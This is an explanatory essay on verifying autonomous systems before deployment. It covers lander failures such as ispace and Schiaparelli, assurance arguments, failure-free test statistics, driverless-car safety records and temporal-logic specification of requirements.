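# Verifying the behaviour of autonomous systems before they are used

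## What verification in advance is meant to establish

Verifying an autonomous system means trying to establish, before anyone relies on it, whether it will meet the requirements its builders have set. Autonomous systems are machines that make their own decisions, such as aircraft controllers, driverless cars, inspection drones and spacecraft that land themselves. Engineers verify ordinary software too, but they can often release it, watch how it fails and repair it. With a driverless car in traffic or a lander above the Moon, even one serious failure may be unacceptable, so engineers need the evidence beforehand.

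Japanese company ispace's first lunar lander failed in this way on 26 April 2023. According to the company's analysis, published a month later (ispace, 2023), the lander completed its planned deceleration and slowed, upright, to less than one metre per second, but its software had computed its altitude as zero while it was still about five kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out and then, the company believes, fell the rest of the way.

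As ispace's lander passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about three kilometres high, the altitude reading from its sensor jumped. The software found a larger gap between this reading and its own estimate than the designers had expected, so it classified the reading as a sensor fault and rejected the sensor's data from then on. The designers had included this filter in case the sensor broke. ispace traced the mistake partly to a decision to move the landing site after the critical design review, which it had completed in February 2021. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reports that the original site was a flat plain and the new one was Atlas, an impact crater more than 50 miles wide. The team ran numerous landing simulations, but these did not adequately represent the terrain along the route.

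A long run of successful simulations did not justify predicting that this lander would land. The European Space Agency had a similar experience with its Mars lander Schiaparelli in 2016. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* describes an unexpectedly fast rotation under the parachute, which briefly exceeded the range of the instrument that measured it. The navigation software then computed a negative altitude, and the craft behaved as if it had landed when it was still some 3.7 kilometres up. Engineers later reproduced this behaviour in simulation, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*. BBC News' *Schiaparelli* reported that the inquiry's root causes included insufficient computer modelling of the parachute's dynamics. A simulator could therefore show the fault when given the relevant erroneous data, but evidently nobody had supplied such data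 in time.

### The terms

An autonomous system decides how to achieve a goal that people set, with little human intervention, in surroundings that nobody fully controls. This definition follows Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a consensus paper from a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. They concede that there is no universally agreed definition of autonomy. Theirs does not require intelligence, so a fairly simple machine can qualify.

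Leahy and colleagues contrast autonomous systems with a robot in an assembly plant, which they call automated. The robot may work alone, and even cleverly, but the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. On this view, the difference depends as much on the surroundings as on the machine. The same robot arm would be much harder to predict in a private kitchen with a child and a dog. The ispace lander is somewhere near the border between automated and autonomous, because its route was known but it met something along the way that its designers had not prepared it for.

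*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes systems by where their decisions come from. An automatic system follows decisions that a programmer may have coded beforehand. An adaptive system responds to feedback from its environment, while a fully autonomous one chooses based on its own goals and a changing context. Autonomy comes in degrees, and industry scales run from level 1, essentially human control, to level 5, where the system makes all the decisions. Most systems deployed at the time were at the lower levels.

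Many autonomous systems contain a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules, but a system can be autonomous without one. The filter behind the ispace lander's error was a deliberate design feature, and the company's account does not attribute the error to training. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of approach as a compromise, because explicit symbolic reasoning is often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine learning typically scales better to complicated tasks.

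Verification establishes whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation establishes whether those requirements are the right ones for the need. In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA document on what would justify approving a product for use on aircraft, Holloway (2019) repeats engineers' old phrases for the two: building the system right, and specifying the right system. The document's formal definitions avoid the words "verification" and "validation" because readers tend to ignore definitions of words they think they already know. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets the rules for its use. A system can pass verification and still not deserve certification if its requirements were bad.

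### Autonomy against foresight

People want autonomy where they cannot foresee the circumstances, or where the circumstances vary too much for a programmer to write a response to each, but whoever approves a system has to foresee how it will behave. Leahy and colleagues point out that the variety of situations rules out exhaustive testing as the main method, and that nobody can model an aspect of the environment that is unknown.

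Holloway thinks it is fair to expect a team to anticipate "foreseeable operating conditions", which he defines as all known normal and abnormal conditions, both inside and outside the product. He warns against two mistakes. A team can dismiss conceivable conditions because they look extremely improbable, or an authority can insist on every circumstance anyone can imagine. He thinks history shows that underestimation is the greater danger. The lunar case supports him, since a crater rim on the way into a crater was foreseeable. Such a failure calls for more diligence, but a condition that no diligent team would have found is a harder problem.

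A builder can verify a system without foreseeing each situation individually, by describing a class of situations and showing that the system behaves acceptably throughout it. This can be done even if nobody can predict which action the system will choose in a given case. A driverless car, for example, might choose any of several routes and still keep a safe distance from other vehicles on all of them. This approach reduces the difficulty of anticipating what the system will face but does not remove it, because someone must still judge whether the class is wide enough.

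### From premises to a prediction

Holloway offers a thought experiment. Suppose a perfect oracle existed, and suppose a certain set of properties was sufficient to make a product suitable for an aircraft. An official could then ask the oracle whether the product had each property and approve it on a yes to all, knowing nothing about how anyone built it. No oracle exists, and Holloway admits that nobody has conclusively demonstrated the sufficiency of his own set of properties either. Officials have to rely on an argument instead. For an autonomous system it runs as follows:

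1. The requirements, if met, give the behaviour people need.
2. The conditions the builders assumed cover the conditions of actual use.
3. The evidence shows that the system as built meets the requirements under those assumed conditions.
4. Neither the system nor its conditions change in a way that voids the evidence.

Anyone who has good grounds for all four is justified in predicting how the system will behave in use. The prediction can be no more certain than the weakest of the four, so a flawless proof based on the wrong assumptions about terrain would not have saved the lander.

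Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the core of this reasoning as a formula. Let m be a model of the system and x the data and other materials from the design stage. Let w be the real system and e the environment it meets, and let u stand for all four together. Ĝ is a property that the model has, G is the matching property of the real system, and A is the set of assumptions that connects them. With ⊨ read as "satisfies":

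(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The formula means that if the model has the property and the assumptions are true, the real system also has the property. If an assumption is false, the result about the model is still mathematically correct but gives no assurance about the real system. One example of an assumption is that the observations a system makes in use follow the same statistical distribution as the data its builders used to train and calibrate it. The formula does not cover whether G is worth having, which is a matter for validation.

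Li and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions supporting 321 guarantees. The papers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated assumptions about neural components explicitly. The survey left out papers without obvious guarantees, so these gaps are in work that did claim to guarantee something.

Software can meet its specification and still behave wrongly if the specification doesn't match what people need. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds, aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software kept reverse thrust off unless the landing gear on both sides was compressed. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that the software met this specification, but people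 needed a system that blocked reverse thrust only in the air. The designers had in effect assumed that an aircraft with uncompressed gear is flying. The official accident report blamed the crew for not abandoning the landing, so the case does not settle what caused the crash. Requirements written in everyday language can also fail to specify what people need. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example "Maintain a safe distance", which has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context, the uncertainty and the environment.

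Software with an excellent record can still fail when its operating conditions change. The National Research Council notes that the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable on that rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its operating environment no longer held, and the rocket failed catastrophically.

Besides testing, the main evidence that the system meets its requirements is either formal or process-based. Formal evidence is a mathematical proof that a model or program satisfies a property in every case the model covers. Its value depends on how closely the model matches the machine. Process-based evidence comes from how people specified, built, reviewed and tested the system, and from the records they kept. It can cover parts of a system that nobody knows how to model, but the National Research Council warns that even an organisation with the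 very best process can produce seriously flawed software.

Verification has to cover the system as built, which may not behave as it did in simulation. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robot arm for grasping debris in space, in which engineers formalised 20 requirements, proved some properties in advance and monitored others during operation. Experiments on a physical testbed exposed gaps between requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware could do. Evidence is harder to get for systems with learned components. *ScenicProver* (2025), which presents a software framework for combining tests and proofs, describes full verification of such systems as long intractable, partly because the components are black boxes. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, summarises a case in which engineers tried to assure a neural network that monitored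 the health of an aircraft battery. The engineers could show that the network would do no unacceptable harm, but because of limits on how representative the data were, they could not fully show that its specification captured what people wanted or that the network met it.

Assurance given before a system is used may not last. The National Research Council writes that "A modified system is a new system", and a local repair can alter the behaviour of code that nobody touched. Conditions can also change while the system stays the same. The Council gives the example of a protection system for an industrial process that may fail once in a thousand demands. At the assumed rate of ten demands a year, that is one failure a century. If the plant actually makes a thousand demands a year, the same equipment will fail about once a year, without any new defect. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured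 Autonomy*, expect the surroundings of autonomous systems to change abruptly and sometimes to include adversaries, and they conclude that nobody can give assurance once and for all.

### What the premises rule out

The argument is useful well before the machine is finished. The National Research Council holds that builders usually cannot assemble strong evidence once a system is built, so they have to produce it during development. The need for evidence then affects which features they include, how they divide the system into parts and even which programming language they use. Verification therefore guides design, because each premise of the argument rules out some machines that an engineer could otherwise build.

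If the requirements must capture what people need, a builder should give the machine only tasks for which someone can write down acceptable behaviour. The builder can also limit the machine's use so that the assumed conditions cover it. Carmakers do this with an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work. Mousavi and colleagues expect developers to begin with something like motorway driving and widen the domain gradually.

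Designers who need evidence about a system have reason to choose parts that people can inspect. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, an aid for hospital emergency triage. Its designers chose an engine that applies rules specified by clinicians, so that others could examine its reasoning, and they left the final judgement to the clinician. In a proposed design for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities, the safety system is physically separate from the control system. A builder can also stop a learned component from learning after delivery, which keeps the evidence valid for longer but prevents the machine from learning while in use.

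The idea of designing for proof is about fifty years old. According to EDP Analyzer (1979), the US Department of Defense contracted the research institute SRI in 1973 to design a highly secure operating system and be able to prove it secure, and SRI developed a rigorous method of system development to do so. Aviation came to rely heavily on prescribed development processes. In 2007 the National Research Council argued for explicit claims backed by direct evidence about the product. The work Holloway describes began at a US Federal Aviation Administration workshop in December 2015. In June 2026, Farrell and colleagues still called the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

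These restrictions mostly reduce the system's autonomy. If a builder narrows the conditions until every decision is predictable, the system is no more autonomous than a factory robot. The National Research Council accepts that this loss will sometimes be too great. Its first remedy is to reduce the system's functions and complexity. If no acceptable compromise exists, it says, it may not be possible to build the system with the technology of the day.

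## What testing can and cannot predict about rare failures

Running a machine and counting its failures gives the most direct evidence that it meets its requirements. This works well when a moderate failure rate is tolerable. When the tolerable rate is very low, the test would take too long to finish before the machine goes into use.

### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). If testers run it for T hours and see no failure, high values of λ become hard to believe, since a system with such a rate would probably have failed by then. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

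e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

A thousand hours of testing without a failure supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is at most three per thousand hours. If one failure occurs during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7 per thousand hours.

The same formula shows how long a test must run to support a claim. A common requirement for civil transport aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years, and testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the requirement is not unreasonable. Even at that failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years,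 and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They also note that the official figure excluded software faults.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies a similar calculation to driverless cars, using miles. If a car's reliability R is its probability of completing a mile without failure, then n miles without failure give confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ that its reliability is at least R. For rare failures and 95% confidence, this is the same 3/T rule. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do at least as well would take 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

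This is the easiest case, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone during the test. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for imperfect cars and for commoner outcomes:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, with no failure during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
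| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. A smaller improvement takes more miles to detect, and 5% fewer deaths would require 215 billion. The human benchmark also changes. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the required 275 million miles falls to about 224 million.

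### Attempts to shorten the test

Software does not wear out, but it still has a failure rate because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable sequence, and sooner or later one of them triggers a fault. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) explain this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also looked for ways to get by with less testing, but found none that could demonstrate the low failure rates life-critical systems need.

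One approach is to repair a program each time it fails and project the improvement forward with a statistical "reliability growth model". Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program still failed on 98% of inputs after engineers removed one bug, but on fewer than 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs before the model predicted a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. The shortest such time among the six programs in the experiment was 45,000 years.

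Debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most frequent failures are usually removed first. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nothing in the earlier record limits how bad that fault might be. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last repair.

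Speeding up the test helps only with systems that receive inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years. A flight-control system takes ten or more inputs every second, so checking them at that speed would save no time.

Hardware engineers get very high reliability from ordinary parts by running several in parallel, and software engineers have tried to do the same. Three teams each write a version of the program, and the system uses the majority output. It then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. At one run per second, that is about one failure in a hundred million hours, even though each version's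 failure rate is high enough to measure by testing. But Butler and Finelli show that if the failures are not independent, the chance of failure within an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would imply. Littlewood explains that programmers make similar mistakes, but versions would tend to fail together even if they didn't, because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. If θ is the chance that a version fails on a particular input, the chance that two separately written versions both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs. This is larger than the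 square of the average θ by the variance of θ, so the versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

Engineers also cannot establish by testing that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. Littlewood accepts that several versions usually do better than one, but nobody can say how much better in a given case.

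Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer should expect of a system that has never failed. They use Bayesian statistics, in which the observer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that a system with t₀ clean hours behind it survives another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only an even chance of another thousand. An observer who wants to be 95% sure can predict only about 53 more hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini argue that disagreements over how to represent ignorance in a formula cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An observer with more favourable starting beliefs can claim more. But to claim an even chance of surviving a million hours after a test of a thousand, the observer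 essentially has to believe it before the test begins, and that belief needs its own evidence.

Testing can support more modest claims. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers measure its failures per demand. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, so supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands takes 46,000 demands without failure. Littlewood reports that engineers ran such a test on the Sizewell system.

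He also describes how a backup could support a stronger reliability claim than tests of the main system alone. Suppose tests show that a complex main system fails on at most one demand in 10,000. A much simpler system backs it up, and experts put the chance that this backup contains any fault at 1 in 100. Assume pessimistically that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. The pair then fails on about one demand in a million, provided that a fault in the backup does not make failure of the main system more likely. That condition is easier to believe than the claim that two complex programs fail independently. However, no test of feasible length could confirm the combined figure, and the 1 in 100 is still a matter of judgement.

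### Whether tests resemble use

All these calculations assume that the test situations come from the same mix that the system will meet in use. The Sizewell software went through intensive tests, but according to Littlewood they were not statistically representative of real demands. Experts agreed that the evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, instead of the one in 10,000 originally required.

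Even a simple physical test depends on judgements about what it represents. To check that a new jet engine can survive bird strikes, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), a study of why the US Federal Aviation Administration delegates so much certification to manufacturers, describes the disputes behind this test. Engines are too expensive to destroy in large numbers, so the agency wants each shot to reproduce the worst case, and someone has to decide what that is. In most modern engines the critical stress is on the leading edge of a fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird could shift the worst of the stress to the blade's root.

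The prescribed speed for firing the bird is 200 knots, roughly that of an aircraft taking off or landing. Critics want 250, the speed limit below 10,000 feet. The agency answers that a faster bird would make the test easier, because of how much of the bird each blade slices off and at what angle, but the pilots' association doubts that anyone has proved this. Downer concludes that there are no objective or definitive answers. That seems too strong here, since engineers could fire birds at both speeds and compare the damage. But doing so for every setting of every test would be too expensive, so some settings will always depend on judgement.

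With driverless cars, it is harder to tell whether test conditions match real ones. In a 2018 letter in *How Driverless Cars Think*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher David Danks and a colleague at Carnegie Mellon University call approval standards such as "accident-free miles driven" misguided. Such figures are informative only if the test conditions resemble future use. Deep neural networks make this hard to establish, because two scenes that look alike to a person may differ in a way that affects the network. Danks and his colleague propose that developers disclose the model they use to link test scenarios to deployment and how they validated it. Developers would also have to give credible evidence that their scenarios cover enough of the likely conditions and that the car performs safely in them.

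Disclosure would let outsiders examine an assumption that otherwise stays hidden, though it would not make the tests more representative. It would be just as useful for the scenario tests that some laws require. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) make a related demand in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report on testing military systems. They say testers need to see how a system reaches its decisions, because otherwise they cannot infer what it will do in situations they have not tried. They also found that developers' claims to proprietary secrecy had turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes.

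A computer can simulate millions of hours of driving quickly, but the 3/T rule then limits only the rate of failures that the simulator can reproduce. The real failure rate is λ = λ₁ + λ₂, where λ₁ comes from situations that the simulator represents correctly and λ₂ from everything else. A billion simulated hours without a failure show that λ₁ is at most about three per billion hours, but they put no limit on λ₂. The crater rim that misled the ispace lander was one of the situations that contribute to λ₂. Littlewood points out that some industries, including aviation and nuclear power, have long been able to simulate operation accurately. A city street is probably harder to simulate, because the simulator has to reproduce the behaviour of pedestrians and other drivers.

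Simulation is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested, and it crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that nobody had known about. A few thousand miles are enough to reject a system this bad, even if the simulator is not very accurate. Showing that a system crashes less often than people do requires far more miles and a simulator that reproduces rare situations accurately.

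### What driverless fleets have shown

Some systems prove as reliable as their makers claimed. Littlewood mentions recent civil aircraft whose service records matched engineers' earlier claims. Driverless taxis now have a substantial record too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's own figures, according to which its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human at the wheel by December 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026.

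The published comparisons cover fewer miles than this total. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. The rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes another comparison, based on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving new cars with modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. All four reductions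 were statistically significant.

The reliability of these percentages depends partly on the human benchmark. Many ordinary crashes never reach the police, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. Kusano and colleagues corrected for underreporting, as well as for types of road and vehicle. If their benchmark were still twice as high as it should be, the 80% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 60%, but the 55% reduction in police-reported crashes would shrink to 10%. The injury finding is therefore much more robust to errors in the benchmark. The insurance comparison is a useful check because it does not rely on police records.

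There is strong evidence that these cars did better than human drivers for injuries and insured damage, on the roads where they operated. Deaths are still too rare to support a similar conclusion. At 2013 national rates, human drivers covering 56.7 million miles would have about 44 reported injuries and fewer than one death. Even after 200 million miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the cars' death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, above the 2022 human rate of 1.34. City driving has a different death rate, so the national figure is only a rough guide.

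If driverless cars reduce deaths by as much as they seem to reduce injuries, testing could show fairly soon that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. A fleet with one-fifth of the human rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles would have about an 87% chance of causing no more than two deaths over 470 million miles. Even with two deaths, the upper confidence limit on the fleet's death rate would be just below the human rate. If the real improvement is only 20%, showing it would take billions of miles.

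This kind of record cannot justify the decision to deploy, because it exists only after deployment. Passengers and other road users faced the risk while the miles accumulated, before anyone could know how the comparison would turn out. Littlewood himself says that knowing a system has been reliable is very different from claiming before deployment that it will be. Waymo's mileage also cannot show that a new version of the software would perform as well, or that the current version would do so in a city with snow.

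Fleet data can still support a prediction about the next step in deployment if that step is small. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use, together with regulations that change as evidence comes in. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly, Porter and colleagues suggest a similar approach, which they compare to training junior doctors. The system first goes into supervised use with only its least risky capability and records what it would have done with the riskier ones. Testers use these records to decide what to allow next. The first step still needs some other justification, so this approach can't justify using a lunar lander, which has only one step.

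## Stating requirements and operating conditions

Builders usually start with a requirement in ordinary language. To check a machine against it, they need a specification, which is a version of the requirement precise enough for someone to decide whether a given run of the machine met it.

Stopping at least ten feet short of a pedestrian, an example from Leahy and colleagues, is easy to ask for but much harder to specify.

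### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. The operator G, "always", means that what follows is true at every moment from now on. The operator F, "eventually", means that it is true at some moment, now or later. Let p mean that a pedestrian is in the car's path, let v be the car's speed, and read the arrow as "if … then". A first attempt might be:

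G(p → F(v = 0))

The translated requirement is that whenever a pedestrian is in the path, the car is standing still then or at some later time. This omits the three metres. It also sets no deadline, so a car that runs the pedestrian over and stops an hour later satisfies it. No test could show that a car violates the requirement, because a car that has not stopped yet might still stop.

Signal temporal logic, a version of the notation for measured quantities, lets engineers add time limits, such as F[0,4] for "within four seconds". But a car can hit someone within four seconds, so the distance has to go in as well. Let d be the distance in metres between the bumper and the pedestrian:

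G((p ∧ d < 3) → v = 0)

Now the car must be standing still whenever a pedestrian in its path is less than three metres away. No car could always comply, since somebody may step off the kerb two metres in front of it. A car that takes τ seconds to react and then brakes at b metres per second squared travels vτ + v²/(2b) metres before it stops. At 50 km/h, with half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², that is about 21 metres. The builder can therefore demand the three-metre gap only if the pedestrian enters the path at least 24 metres ahead. Let q mean that a pedestrian is in the path and was at least vτ + v²/(2b) + 3 metres away on entering it, with v as the car's speed at that moment:

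G((q ∧ d < 3) → v = 0)

The brakes can do this as long as the pedestrian does not run towards the car. The formula does not cover what a good driver does earlier, such as slowing down because children are playing on the pavement. A car that never moves also satisfies the formula, so the builder needs a second one, F(arrived), which requires the car to reach its destination eventually. Specialists call the first kind of formula, which rules out something bad, a safety property, and the second kind, which requires something good, a liveness property.

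People are poor at noticing such omissions. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and temporal-logic specifications that constrained the blue team's plans. Participants had to say whether each specification was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win. Half of the specifications were valid, and participants were right 45% of the time on average, slightly less than if they had always answered "valid". They usually failed to spot specifications that allowed the blue team to lose, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference.

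The game is artificial, and only 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar with formal methods, so professionals working on their own system may well do better. The direction of the errors should still worry a builder, because a reviewer inclined to approve specifications will let through ones that permit an accident.

### Pedestrians and pixels

The formula is about pedestrians and distances, but the car receives pixels from cameras and readings from other sensors. Some part of the car, usually a neural network, has to turn these into p and d. To verify that part separately, a builder would want a specification such as "for every image that contains pedestrians, the network reports all of them". Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues point out in *CAMUS* (2019) that nobody can write this specification formally. Any grid of colour values is technically an image, but few make sense, and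 nobody can describe exactly which ones show pedestrians, given all the possible weather and camera angles. A rule that could identify these images without mistakes would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

An engineer can define a pedestrian by legs, a torso, arms and a head, but *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes that these parts are just as impossible to specify. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for making driverless cars verifiable, developers use machine learning for perception because they have no concise description of the right output for each input. They could avoid describing realistic images by having a proof tool check every possible grid of pixels, but the tool then always finds failures. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) reports that experts reject these failures because the images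 look nothing like what a camera would record.

A builder can instead choose a substitute that sensors can measure. *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems* (Grimm, Hartzog and Smart, 2017) gives the example of a robot that guards a factory. A "person" is defined as a person-shaped blob in an infrared image, and "equipment" as any obstacle, other than a wall, that a laser detects at knee height. Engineers can test both definitions, but neither is quite what the factory's owner meant. The laser has trouble with tall, thin objects, so the customer might agree, as an operating condition, to keep those in containers where the robot works.

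Sifakis (2018), one of the inventors of an automatic proof method called model checking, writes in *System Design in the Era of IoT* that modern machine learning techniques "cannot be verified". He argues that nobody develops them from requirements, such as a statement of how a dog looks different from a cat. They learn the difference from examples, much as children do, so there is no stated requirement to verify them against.

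He is right that perception has no complete specification, but his claim is too strong for learned components in general. Engineers can check a component against a property that played no part in its training if someone can state the property. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a neural network for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. Its inputs have definite meanings, such as the position of the other aircraft, and researchers have proved several safety properties of it.

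People can state some requirements even for perception. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives the example that a system must assign each newly detected object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. This rule is relevant to the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, where sensors detected the pedestrian but the software never settled on one class for her. However, a system that consistently classified every pedestrian as a plastic bag would satisfy the rule. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) suggests other properties, such as object permanence, which means that objects continue to exist when they are out of the camera's view.

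Builders can also state performance requirements in numbers. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) separates what a system should perceive from how well it should perceive it, such as at what range and how quickly. Engineers can measure how well a system perceives by testing it on images that people have labelled. The labels replace the missing definition, but only for those images.

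Girard-Satabin and colleagues get a complete specification by moving the problem into a simulator. There, someone first sets the number and positions of the pedestrians, and the program then draws the image, so the right answer comes with it. Let s be a choice of settings, S the set of all such choices, g the simulator and f the network. The requirement is:

∀s ∈ S: Φ(s, f(g(s)))

Φ defines which outputs are correct for the task given the simulator's settings, and the network must satisfy it on the image produced by every choice of settings. A proof would cover every image the simulator can draw, including those nobody has looked at, but would not show that the network responds correctly to a real pedestrian whom the simulator draws badly.

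A year before Sifakis wrote, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed a way around his objection. They list five challenges for anyone who wants to prove that a system using AI is correct:

1. modelling the environment, when it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter in rush-hour traffic;
2. specifying what the system and its learned components should do;
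3. modelling a component that has thousands of parameters and may go on learning;
4. finding methods fast enough to generate realistic tests and carry out proofs for systems of this size;
5. designing the system to be correct from the outset, instead of checking it only afterwards.

One recommendation for systems with learned components is to specify the behaviour of the whole system, without an exact specification of the learned component. For example, "keep a minimum distance from every object" is a precise requirement on a car that does not mention neural networks. An approximate specification of the component, inferred from how it behaves, could be enough for testing it.

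This answers the objection that there is nothing to verify. The three-metre formula already applies to the car as a whole, but showing that a car satisfies it is much harder than writing it. Someone still has to find out how often the network gets p and d wrong, and whether the rest of the car can compensate when it does.

### Dividing a requirement among the parts

A target for the whole car is usually too broad for the engineers who design its parts. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a target of fewer than one accident per million hours in daylight on major highways. In conventional systems, engineers turn such a target into reliability requirements on the sensors, the control system and the actuators, such as the brakes. They might allow 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours for sensing, 0.3 for planning and 0.2 for braking. These add up to one failure per million hours, but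 that total limits accidents only if every accident begins with a part failing to meet its requirement.

The three-metre rule can fail without any such failure. Suppose the builder divides it as follows, for a car travelling at 50 km/h:

- Sensing reports any pedestrian in the path up to 30 metres ahead, within 0.3 seconds.
- Planning orders full braking within another 0.2 seconds.
- The brakes slow the car by at least 7 m/s² on a dry road.

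The car needs 24 metres to stop, so the division of requirements between the teams works if a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. On a wet road where the tyres allow a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the car needs 34 metres. It would hit the pedestrian at about 20 km/h, although each team could prove that its part had met its requirement.

The builder therefore has to check the division as well as the parts:

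sensing ∧ planning ∧ braking ∧ assumptions ⇒ the requirement on the whole car

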